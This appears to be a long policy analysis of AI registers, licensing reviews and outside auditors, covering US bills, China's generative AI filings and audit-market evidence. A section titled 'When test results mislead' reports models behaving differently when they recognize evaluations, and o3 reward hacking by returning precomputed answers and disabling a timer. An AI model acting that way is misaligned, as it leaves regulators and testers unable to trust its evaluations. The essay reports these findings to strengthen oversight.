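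Software had checked that companies filled in the required boxes, but it couldn't assess whether the science was good enough. An AI agency has few enough filings to check them all. If 24 arrive in a year and two reviewers spend two days repeating one important test from each, the work takes 96 days of staff time, less than half of one employee's working year. The agency should choose the test after the developer files, so that the developer can't prepare only that one.

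Some companies never register. Several American states require *data brokers*, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, to join a public list. In June 2025 two advocacy groups, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared the lists in four states. They found 291 companies that had registered in another of these states but not in California, and 524 that had registered in another but not in Texas. The states define data brokers differently, so some of these companies may have had no duty to register. The groups also couldn't use this comparison to find brokers that hadn't registered anywhere.

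Frontier developers are much easier to find, but a little-known company could still train a powerful model by renting chips or copying a larger model's answers. An AI agency should compare its register with the EU's list, records from cloud companies and new models that appear online. For each mismatch, it should write to the company and ask it to register or explain why it doesn't have to. New York hasn't explained how it will handle companies that don't register. A spokesperson declined to give details, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

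A register can also collect a lot of information that nobody uses. A 1995 EU law generally required organizations to notify a national authority before they processed personal data by computer, although countries could make exceptions. The European Commission estimated in 2012 that these notices cost businesses €130 million a year. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation abolished the general duty to notify in 2018 because it had created paperwork without always improving privacy. Organizations now mostly keep their own records and consult the authority in advance only if a serious risk remains after they have taken precautions.

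A handful of AI developers won't produce nearly that much paperwork, but they could still spend time on useless forms. Each year the agency should count how often its staff used each field in a decision. If nobody has used a field for two years, the agency should drop it or publish a reason to keep it. Incident fields should be exempt, because years without incidents would make them look useless.

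### The regulator's own file

The agency also has to record what it does with the information. For each important decision, it should keep a file with six parts:

- **Evidence received:** every filing and outside report, with its date and source.
- **Tests run:** the model version, method and full results, including tests that failed or gave unclear answers.
- **Dissents:** any reviewer's disagreement, in the reviewer's own words.
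- **Reasons:** the facts that decided the matter and the options that officials rejected.
- **Contacts:** messages and meetings with the developer, politicians and other interested groups.
- **Later outcomes:** what happened after the decision, including incidents and the cost of any delay.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to write down the facts and main reasons for an emergency order before making it final. The Secretary would also have to include a technical assessment, but only if the department had already published methods for one. That gives officials a reason not to publish any, so the law should require the department to publish them by a fixed date.

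The bill also requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but it doesn't require a record of the advice. If the Under Secretary wanted to stop a model and the Secretary refused, Congress might never find out. Putting a page of advice signed by the Under Secretary in the file would solve this without giving the Under Secretary a veto.

An agency should also record its decisions not to act. Under the bill, a licensed auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then consider an emergency order, but wouldn't have to explain a decision not to issue one. To keep warnings from piling up as they did at Washington Mutual's regulator, an AI agency should assign each serious warning to a named official, who must either act or sign a statement of reasons by a set deadline.

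Recording later outcomes lets the agency check whether its judgments are accurate. Suppose reviewers approve 40 models and estimate for each a 5% chance that someone will defeat its main safeguard within six months. They should expect about two failures, so if eight occur, they were probably too optimistic, and the agency can look for a pattern in the files. At 24 reviews a year, reviewing 40 models would take almost two years, so the agency should also ask reviewers to predict smaller events, such as how many harmful requests will get past a filter.

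The agency can also learn from delays. If it holds back a model for a month and then approves it unchanged, it should record in the file what officials learned during that month.

### Secrets, security and retention

A register of dangerous abilities and weak safeguards would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where the American cybersecurity agency kept chemical plants' security plans. The agency found no evidence that they had copied anything, but it had to warn the plants. Hadfield and colleagues would reduce this danger by leaving the weights and training data with the developer. The body that runs the register could also store detailed results of weapons tests on a separate system with no internet connection, and log everyone who opens a confidential file.

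Some people outside the agency will also need access to its records. New York's new AI research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review safety plans, Infobae reports. The law requires DIGIT to restrict reports on internal use to authorized personnel, so the state should decide in advance which of the center's researchers qualify and what they can keep.

Developers can also redact too much. Under the RAISE Act, they can remove trade secrets and security details from the reports they publish if they describe in general terms what they removed and why. They keep the full version for five years but don't have to send it to DIGIT, which makes excessive redactions hard to detect. The FRONTIER Act is better because the government would normally get an unredacted copy of the reports a developer has to publish about its models. Federal and participating state officials could also challenge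 redactions in an outside auditor's assessment, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review them.

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request government records, so a register's confidential part needs an exemption. New York exempts incident reports and reports on risks from internal use. However, the amendment's exemption for the internal-use reports mistakenly cites section 1421, while developers file those quarterly summaries under section 1422. A court would probably understand what lawmakers meant, but lawmakers should correct the number.

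The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts the outside auditors' assessments and supporting material from disclosure, but not incident reports. Those could be withheld only under the general federal exemptions, including the one for confidential business information. The Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in 2019, ruling that a company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Trade secrets therefore already have considerable protection. A new exemption should cover specific dangerous information, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard, and should expire for each document once the danger has passed.

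States may also want to share reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass reports to other government bodies and exempts those reports from New York's freedom-of-information law. But that exemption doesn't bind another state, whose own law might require it to release the same report. DIGIT should check the recipient's law before sending anything sensitive.

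Five years is too short for many of these records. If Pellworth publishes a redacted report in 2027 and people use the model until 2034, it could destroy the full version two years before the model goes out of use. The Army laboratory at Dugway sent out live anthrax for 12 years, and under a five-year limit, the records for more than half of that period could have been destroyed before anyone looked. The FRONTIER Act has a better rule for yearly compliance audits. A large developer would keep them for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

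An AI agency should apply a similar rule to everything in a model's entry. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can know when the last copy stops running, so the agency should keep the entry until it decides in writing that the model no longer matters. It should keep its own decision files permanently, since they are small and later reviewers will need them to understand old mistakes. Raw test data takes up much more space and may contain dangerous instructions. The agency can delete this data sooner, as long as it keeps the results, the method and a record of who approved the deletion.

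## Reviewing an application for a license

Officials reviewing a license application must decide whether a developer may release its model, whereas a register entry only informs them of what the developer has built. They usually have to decide within weeks and on incomplete evidence. American law has no procedure for this decision, so this section proposes one that draws on pending bills, China's filing system and the licensing failures described earlier.

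### One application from start to finish

Suppose Pellworth, the invented developer, wants to offer a new model called Osprey to the public while keeping its weights private. The time limits are in working days.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early meeting | Case manager, who agrees a test plan | 60 days before the planned release | Pellworth can still apply, but gets the standard test plan |
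| Completeness check | Case manager | 5 days after filing | The application counts as complete |
| Evidence file and independent tests | Lead reviewer, who signs the results | 21 days, plus one extension of 21 days with written reasons | The case goes forward with the results that exist |
| Decision and conditions | Head of the licensing office | 5 days after the results | Pellworth can begin a limited release, unless the lead reviewer has signed a finding of serious danger |
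| Modification | Lead reviewer | 10 days after notice | Pellworth can make the change, unless it is on a list that always needs a full review |
| Renewal | Head of the licensing office | Every year; Pellworth applies 60 days before expiry | The old license stays valid until the decision |
| Revocation | Head of the licensing office | 10 days for Pellworth to answer or fix the problem, then 10 to decide | The license stays valid, unless an emergency order suspends it |

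At the early meeting, Pellworth and the case manager agree on which version of Osprey the agency will test and what tools the model will have. Beijing's internet regulator gives applicants similar one-on-one guidance. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that this guidance helped shorten the process. But a case manager who has spent weeks coaching Pellworth may want Osprey to pass, so somebody else should judge the application.

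The completeness check lets an official pause the review of an application by finding that required information is missing. Frances Kelsey used this power at the FDA to delay thalidomide's approval, but a less scrupulous official could use it to hold up a company indefinitely. The agency should therefore publish a checklist, name all the missing items at once and pause the review a second time only if new facts emerge.

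Pellworth's evidence file would contain the company's test results, including failures, along with Osprey's known weaknesses and a plan for monitoring it after release. Reviewers would repeat some of Pellworth's tests and run others that the company hasn't seen. They would also need a version of Osprey with its safeguards switched off, to learn what a user could do after getting past them.

If silence counts as approval, as in the American AI Security Act, models can be released without review when the agency is overloaded. But treating silence as refusal lets the agency block a company without giving a reason. Under the compromise in the table, Pellworth could open Osprey to a limited number of users on its own servers, where it can still withdraw the model, but it couldn't publish the weights. The same cap on users should apply to trials before the decision, to close the loophole in the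 thalidomide case.

A useful license condition specifies a measurement, a limit and a consequence. "Pellworth shall monitor misuse" is too vague to enforce. A better condition would require Pellworth to test its filter every month with 1,000 harmful requests and to switch off Osprey's biology answers within a day if more than 50 get through.

China has a workable rule for modifications. Fine-tuning a model or deploying one independently requires a full filing, while an application that directly uses a model already on file needs only a registration, according to Sabio's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a consultancy that sells help with the process. An American office would also need the list of substantial changes suggested for the register, which includes new tools and longer working times.

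Federal law covers part of the last two steps. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a license for a continuing activity doesn't expire while the agency considers a renewal application that arrived on time. An agency must normally give the licensee written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it starts to revoke a license, with exceptions for willful violations and threats to public health or safety. A renewal should involve new tests, because people may have found new ways to use Osprey in the past year.

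### China's filing of generative AI services

China has the closest working example. A provider applies through its local internet regulator, and the national regulator completes the filing. Providers must also file their algorithms separately, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cybersecurity 2026* as a "dual filing" requirement. The algorithm filing is largely a formality, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The generative AI filing is much harder, and the authorities test the model themselves over several rounds.

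The provider has to complete a security assessment first. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that a technical document of March 2024 set the requirements for it. A national standard took effect on November 1, 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It gives these reference quantities and pass rates:

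| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |
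| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The provider must update its question banks at least once a month and repeat the assessment in-house after important model updates. It can't use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from that source is illegal or "unhealthy."

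The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values," including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

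The 31 don't include the ability to help build a weapon, break into computers or escape human control. Some dangerous answers would count as terrorism or a threat to national security, but the assessor grades the model's answers and doesn't measure its capabilities. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that the check on the training data is also mainly about content control. A copy of this system with different questions would still miss most of what American lawmakers worry about.

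The test for questions that the model should answer is worth copying, though, because without it a developer could pass by making the model refuse almost everything. The question bank has to cover China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot can't avoid every sensitive subject.

The pass rates are averages across all risks, so a model can pass while failing every question about one of them. A bank of 2,000 risky questions needs only 50 about terrorism, or 2.5%. A model could fail all 50 and still score 97.5% if it answered the rest acceptably. The refusal test wouldn't necessarily catch this, because only 20 of its 500 questions, or 4%, need to cover each risk, and a model may fail 5%. An American agency could use an average for mild problems, but it should set a separate pass mark for each type of catastrophic risk.

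The latest official count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a filed model. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at the end of 2025 at 748 services. These figures don't represent the number of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

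China completed 133 filings in those two months, while the hypothetical American office described earlier would review 24 models a year. The notice omits the number of refused or withdrawn applications, so outsiders can't calculate the refusal rate.

The provider bears the burden of waiting. Apple Intelligence completed its filing on July 8, 2026, but its launch date in China was still unknown, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. ChinaTalk found the procedure hard to describe because information about it was piecemeal. A company that doesn't know the procedure or the time limit can't tell whether officials are delaying out of caution or for political reasons.

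### The review office in S. 5616

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a U.S. Senate bill, proposed a very different review. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it was never enacted. It would have put a review office in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed official.

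The office would have reviewed only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the bill barred it from requiring evaluations of any others. The developer would test its own model with an evaluation the office had designed and submit the results. The office would compare them with a *baseline risk*, meaning how well a person could create such a threat without a frontier model. It could demand additional materials, but the bill didn't expressly allow it to run the model itself.

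After receiving the developer's notice, the office could choose whether to start a review. If it did, it had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice and report the result within five more days. The bill set no deadline for accepting the notice, so officials could have delayed the start of the review period, as Kelsey did.

However, a delay might not have stopped a release. The bill prohibited deploying a model only after the office had ruled against it, and it didn't say what would happen if the 90 days passed without a ruling. Read literally, it would have let a developer release a model during the review if the developer had tested it and filed a notice. The Commerce Secretary could have written rules on timing, which might have closed this gap.

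If the office blocked a model, it had to explain why. The developer could then ask for another review, which would get priority, or appeal to the Secretary, with 90 days for each. A developer that tried both could wait more than nine months after its first notice for a final answer. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and breaking the Act could cost up to $1 million a day.

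S. 5616 focused much more than China's system on the dangers that justify a license, and it protected developers better against arbitrary refusals. But China's regulator tests models directly and makes companies wait, while the American office would have relied on companies to test themselves. The bill also had no provision for approving a model with conditions, renewing the approval or revoking it. An American licensing law would need all three, and it would need to give the regulator the right to test models itself.

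### What the developer or the agency has to prove

Reviewers also need a rule for turning test results into a decision. Suppose Osprey carries the same risk as the model in the earlier liability example, a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, but would bring society $3 billion in benefits. Reviewers would judge it differently depending on which of three common standards they used.

A *fixed risk ceiling* allows a model only if its risk is below a stated level, however useful the model is. If the ceiling is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, Osprey fails. Aviation regulators use this kind of ceiling. They require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, usually less than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. But they have decades of data on engines and sensors, and nobody has comparable data on AI.

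Under a *benefit-risk* standard, Osprey passes because its benefit of $3 billion is more than its expected harm of $1 billion. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks this way, but a patient who accepts a drug's risk usually gets its benefit too. A pandemic started with Osprey's help would kill people who had never used it. A useful general-purpose model could also pass at almost any level of risk. Officials should still require any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

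Under a *procedural* standard, Osprey passes if Pellworth's records show that it ran the required tests and took the required precautions. China's standard is largely procedural, though it also sets pass marks. Companies can predict the result, and officials have less room to favor a friend, but the 737 MAX showed that a product can meet the rules and still be dangerous.

The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. With a fixed ceiling, the developer normally has to show that the risk is low enough. To be 95% confident that its filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests, Pellworth would need to test it on about 3,000 typical ones without a single miss. It can run that test, but it can't use repeated trials to measure the risk of a pandemic. If the agency instead had to prove that the risk was above the ceiling, it would have the same difficulty, and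 Osprey would probably go on sale.

Under the benefit-risk standard for drugs, the company must prove that its product works and is safe enough to justify its use. Under a procedural standard, it only has to show that it followed the required steps, and an official can then refuse only for a reason the rules recognize. S. 5616 placed the burden of proof on the government, which had to find that the developer hadn't sufficiently reduced the risk. ControlAI would place it on developers by banning certain systems unless someone can make a robust *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

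A sensible rule would divide the burden of proof. For a short published list of dangers, such as help with pathogens, Pellworth should have to show that Osprey adds little to what people can already do with existing models. Officials who want to refuse a license for any other reason should have to prove it. They can weigh benefits when they set the license's conditions, for instance by letting hospitals keep a biology feature that the general public can't use.

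### How many dangerous models get through

Suppose developers submit 100 models and two are dangerous. The tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. On average, the agency holds 1.8 dangerous models (2 × 0.9) and 4.9 harmless ones (98 × 0.05), and misses 0.2 dangerous ones. About 27% of the 6.7 models it holds are dangerous.

| Share of dangerous models caught | Share of harmless models flagged | Models held | Dangerous share of those held | Dangerous models missed |
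|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 6.7 | 27% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 5% | 6.3 | 22% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 5% | 5.9 | 17% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 11.6 | 16% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 10% | 10.8 | 9% | 1.0 |

Even with the better tests, almost three-quarters of the models held are harmless, so the agency should run more tests on a flagged model before refusing it a license. If the agency gave the 6.7 models held a second test that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 1.9 would fail again, and 87% of those would be dangerous. But clearing the others would raise the number of dangerous models missed from 0.2 to almost 0.4. A second test that reused the first one's questions would help much less, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

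If the agency reviews 24 applications a year and its tests miss 0.2 dangerous models per 100 applications, one dangerous model gets through about every 21 years. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, one gets through about every four years. The agency would see little difference at first, because the number of models it holds would fall only from 6.7 to 5.9 per 100 applications.

Repeated applications also weaken the screen. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each time and its developer keeps submitting it unchanged, it has a 19% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and a 41% chance in five. The agency should accept a new application only if the developer has changed something relevant, and should count the earlier failures as evidence.

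### When test results mislead

The 90% figure assumes that a dangerous model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

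Some models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model often recognized safety tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Part of its good behavior in tests may therefore have depended on recognizing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

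Models also cheat to get better scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, the model was supposed to write a faster program, but it found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled the timer. On a larger set of software tasks, o3 cheated in less than 1% of runs. METR thought much of the difference might be because the model could see how the scoring worked on the research tasks.

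These problems affect the screening figures in different ways. If dangerous models behave well because they recognize the test, the agency catches a smaller share of them. A model that cheats on a hacking test may look more capable than it is, which can produce a false alarm. The Hugging Face break-in showed that cheating can also harm outsiders.

Testers can make both problems less common by hiding the scoring software, building tasks from real users' sessions with permission, and reading the full record of each run, not just the score. They can also give a model extra training on a dangerous task to bring out abilities it didn't show at first. None of this proves that an ability is absent. Reviewers should record a weak result as "not found with these methods" and describe how hard they tried.

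A license can make up for some of the remaining uncertainty with conditions that apply after release. Smith proposes continuously testing deployed models and monitoring their inputs and outputs for dangerous behavior. Pellworth could compare how Osprey behaves in tests and in use. If Osprey refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests in tests but only 80 of 100 similar ones from real users, the tests overstated its safety, and Pellworth should have to tell the agency within days.

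A gradual release gives the company time to make this comparison, but it mostly reveals common problems. Suppose 10,000 people each send Osprey 100 requests in the first month, for a total of one million. A failure that happens once in a million requests has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and monitors might not recognize it. The company can't monitor use this way once the weights are public, so the agency should demand stronger evidence before approving an open release, including tests of versions that outsiders have retrained to remove the safeguards.

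## Licensing and supervising outside auditors

Government agencies struggle to hire the experts they need to review AI models themselves. Lawmakers could instead have the government license private auditors to assess developers. The FRONTIER Act would do this for the largest companies, and its auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), could pay experts more than a federal agency can.

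The idea comes largely from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, who also co-wrote the national registry proposal, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and private regulators apply for licenses by showing their methods can achieve it. Every developer must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. Officials mostly watch the results and revoke the license of any regulator whose clients do badly.

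The threat of losing a license is supposed to stop auditors from competing by being lenient, but it works poorly when harm is rare. Suppose a lenient auditor approves ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that none of them does so is about 90% (0.99^10) over one year and about 60% over five. Officials who wait for bad outcomes will usually see a clean record, so they have to judge the auditor's work directly.

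### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

The July version of the bill has two kinds of audit. Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety plan. This auditor would need technical competence but no license. Very large developers would also need an IVO to assess whether their safety plans and safeguards were good enough. Pellworth, the invented developer with $800 million in annual revenue, would be too small to need an IVO.

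According to the July bill text on Representative Lori Trahan's website, an applicant for an IVO license would submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, how it would prescribe corrections and check them, how it would keep its methods up to date, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

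IVOs would apply the benefit-risk standard from the previous section, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be hard for auditors, because people who know how to test a filter for biology questions may have no idea how much the model would benefit hospitals. Auditors could instead report the risk and let officials weigh it against the benefits.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license after finding any of the following:

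1. The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
3. A change has compromised its independence from the industry.
4. Models it verified have fallen short of the bill's standard.
5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
6. It has failed to comply with its other duties under the bill.

The fourth finding doesn't require a disaster, so officials could revoke a license if their own tests showed that an approved model's safeguards were weak. An IVO could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This defense is fair, but it gives auditors a reason to recommend everything they can think of. A report with 200 recommendations protects the auditor but may obscure the five that matter, so the rules should require auditors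 to rank their recommendations by urgency.

Revocation is also a drastic penalty in a small market. If there are two IVOs and the Under Secretary closes one, its clients can only go to the other, which may not have enough staff to serve them. Officials who foresee this may put up with bad work. They also need milder penalties, such as a fine or a ban on taking new clients.

### What an IVO would do

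An IVO would have a right of access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report, so officials would learn if a developer used those rules to hide information.

The IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. This would make it harder for the developer to negotiate a softer version first, although the developer and the IVO could still discuss drafts informally. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days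 to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

An IVO would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that the risk existed. An auditor reluctant to upset a client could therefore spend weeks deciding whether a risk was imminent. Starting the 72 hours when the auditor first has good reason to suspect such a risk would close this gap.

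The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs, including how many there were, whether they had enough capacity, what kept new ones out and how independent they were from the industry. The first report would be due a year after enactment, which is probably too early to learn much about the market. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year after the first suitable license to hire an IVO. If everything went to schedule, the deadline for hiring one would fall at least 18 months after enactment.

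### State audit laws

Illinois already requires yearly independent audits under SB 315. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July bill's ban on new state requirements was partly aimed at that law. Trahan's November revision would instead keep any state law stricter than the federal one, so the Illinois audit requirement could remain in force.

California followed in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 deals with auditors. As introduced in 2025, it required them to enroll with a state agency before doing an AI audit mandated by state law, and it let anyone report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. This enrollment works like a register, because the state lists auditors without vouching for their competence.

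SB 813 began as a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's market. The attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Such protection gives developers a reason to join, but it also weakens the threat of a lawsuit, which might otherwise lead them to do more than the certifier requires. Lawmakers amended both bills after introduction, so developers and auditors should check the final acts for their duties.

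The July bill would restrict what states can demand of AI developers. Its effect on a state law that regulates only auditors is less clear, and California could argue that enrollment rules would remain valid.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the July bill, each very large developer "shall retain" an IVO, so the developer chooses it. The bill doesn't explicitly specify who pays the IVO, but companies normally pay the auditors they hire. For the yearly compliance audits, the bill bans payments that depend on the result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The Under Secretary could write similar rules for IVOs, but an auditor paid a fixed fee would still want the client to hire it again the next year.

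It's also hard to see how an IVO could prove its independence from the AI industry if all its income came from AI companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Trahan's November revision would have the government assign the auditor, so the developer could no longer shop for a lenient one. The developer could still have some influence if it paid the IVO directly and could dispute the fee, so the final text also needs a rule on payment.

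### The experiment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from pollution control in India. Gujarat required many factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

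The researchers worked with 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. They also ran back-checks, in which engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

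Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The same auditors also reported more accurately under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement probably came from the incentives rather than from selecting more honest people.

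The factories under the new rules then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment and back-checks each contributed.

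### What carries over to AI

The central fund is the easiest part of the Gujarat design to copy. An AI agency could charge each very large developer a fixed amount and pay the auditors itself. Central payment matters more for AI than it did in Gujarat because there are so few clients. If six developers shared three auditors equally and paid them directly, each auditor would have two clients and could lose half its income by offending one of them.

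Random assignment is harder with so few IVOs. With three, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting its favorite in any draw, and will eventually work with all of them. Conflicts of interest or a lack of spare staff may rule out some or even all of the IVOs. An IVO also needs months to understand a frontier developer, so a new draw every year would waste much of what it learned. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed term of perhaps three years, after which the IVO can't immediately return to the same developer.

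Back-checks work only when a second person can repeat the measurement, which is possible for many AI tests. Suppose an IVO falsifies five test results and officials repeat one result in five, chosen at random. They have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of catching at least one false result. The July bill would let the Under Secretary order assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, but it doesn't require regular random checks. Officials should repeat a random sample of results from every report.

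But an auditor's opinion that a company's management takes safety seriously can't be checked by repeating a measurement, as a smoke reading can, and two honest auditors may disagree about it. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard, Keith reports. He has an interest in delay, but he is right that auditors can't be held to account for wrong findings without that definition.

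### Breast implants and a deceived auditor

Even an honest auditor can miss a fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required a private certifier to approve its quality system, and PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV gave notice of its visits, so PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand.

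French regulators uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after doctors reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court later sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison. Thousands of women also sued TÜV, and courts disagreed about what it owed them.

One German patient argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the products or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a product might break the rules had to do whatever was necessary to meet its obligations. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim a few months later. In 2021, an appeals court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent.

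If an auditor's duty begins only when there is a warning, the auditor has little reason to look for warnings. The EU had already changed its rules by the time of the Paris decision. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

An AI developer could similarly deceive an auditor by providing a safer version of its model than the one customers use. The auditor should therefore compare the hash of the model it tested with that of the model on sale, and should be able to take samples without notice. It also needs records that the company made at the time of the events they describe. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an opinion piece, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. PIP's invoices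 could have been useful because they dated from the time of purchase, which made them much harder to fake than an explanation written for an auditor six months later.

The July bill would make it almost impossible to win the kind of case that TÜV lost in Paris. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Even then, an IVO that had followed its duties and the official rules would be protected. Some protection makes sense, because a small auditor could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find insurance. But the bill also protects careless auditors. Congress could make a negligent IVO liable up to a fixed amount that it could afford but would still want to avoid paying, such as several years of its fees.

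### The argument over private auditors

Supporters think auditors can keep up with AI better than written rules can. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, argues that competing IVOs would keep improving their methods instead of following one that Congress had fixed in law. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from AI laboratories. The approach also has unusually broad support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that third-party auditing already appealed to both large developers and safety advocates. Nat Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases.

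OpenAI backs the bill too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A company's support could mean that the rules are workable or that they would place little burden on it.

Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, doubts that outside testing alone can change companies' behavior. She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, where Boeing's own employees had certified parts of the 737 MAX for the government. A September paper she co-wrote warns that auditing could be captured or become a "regulatory moat" that protects established companies. It also notes that industry proposals mostly cover catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

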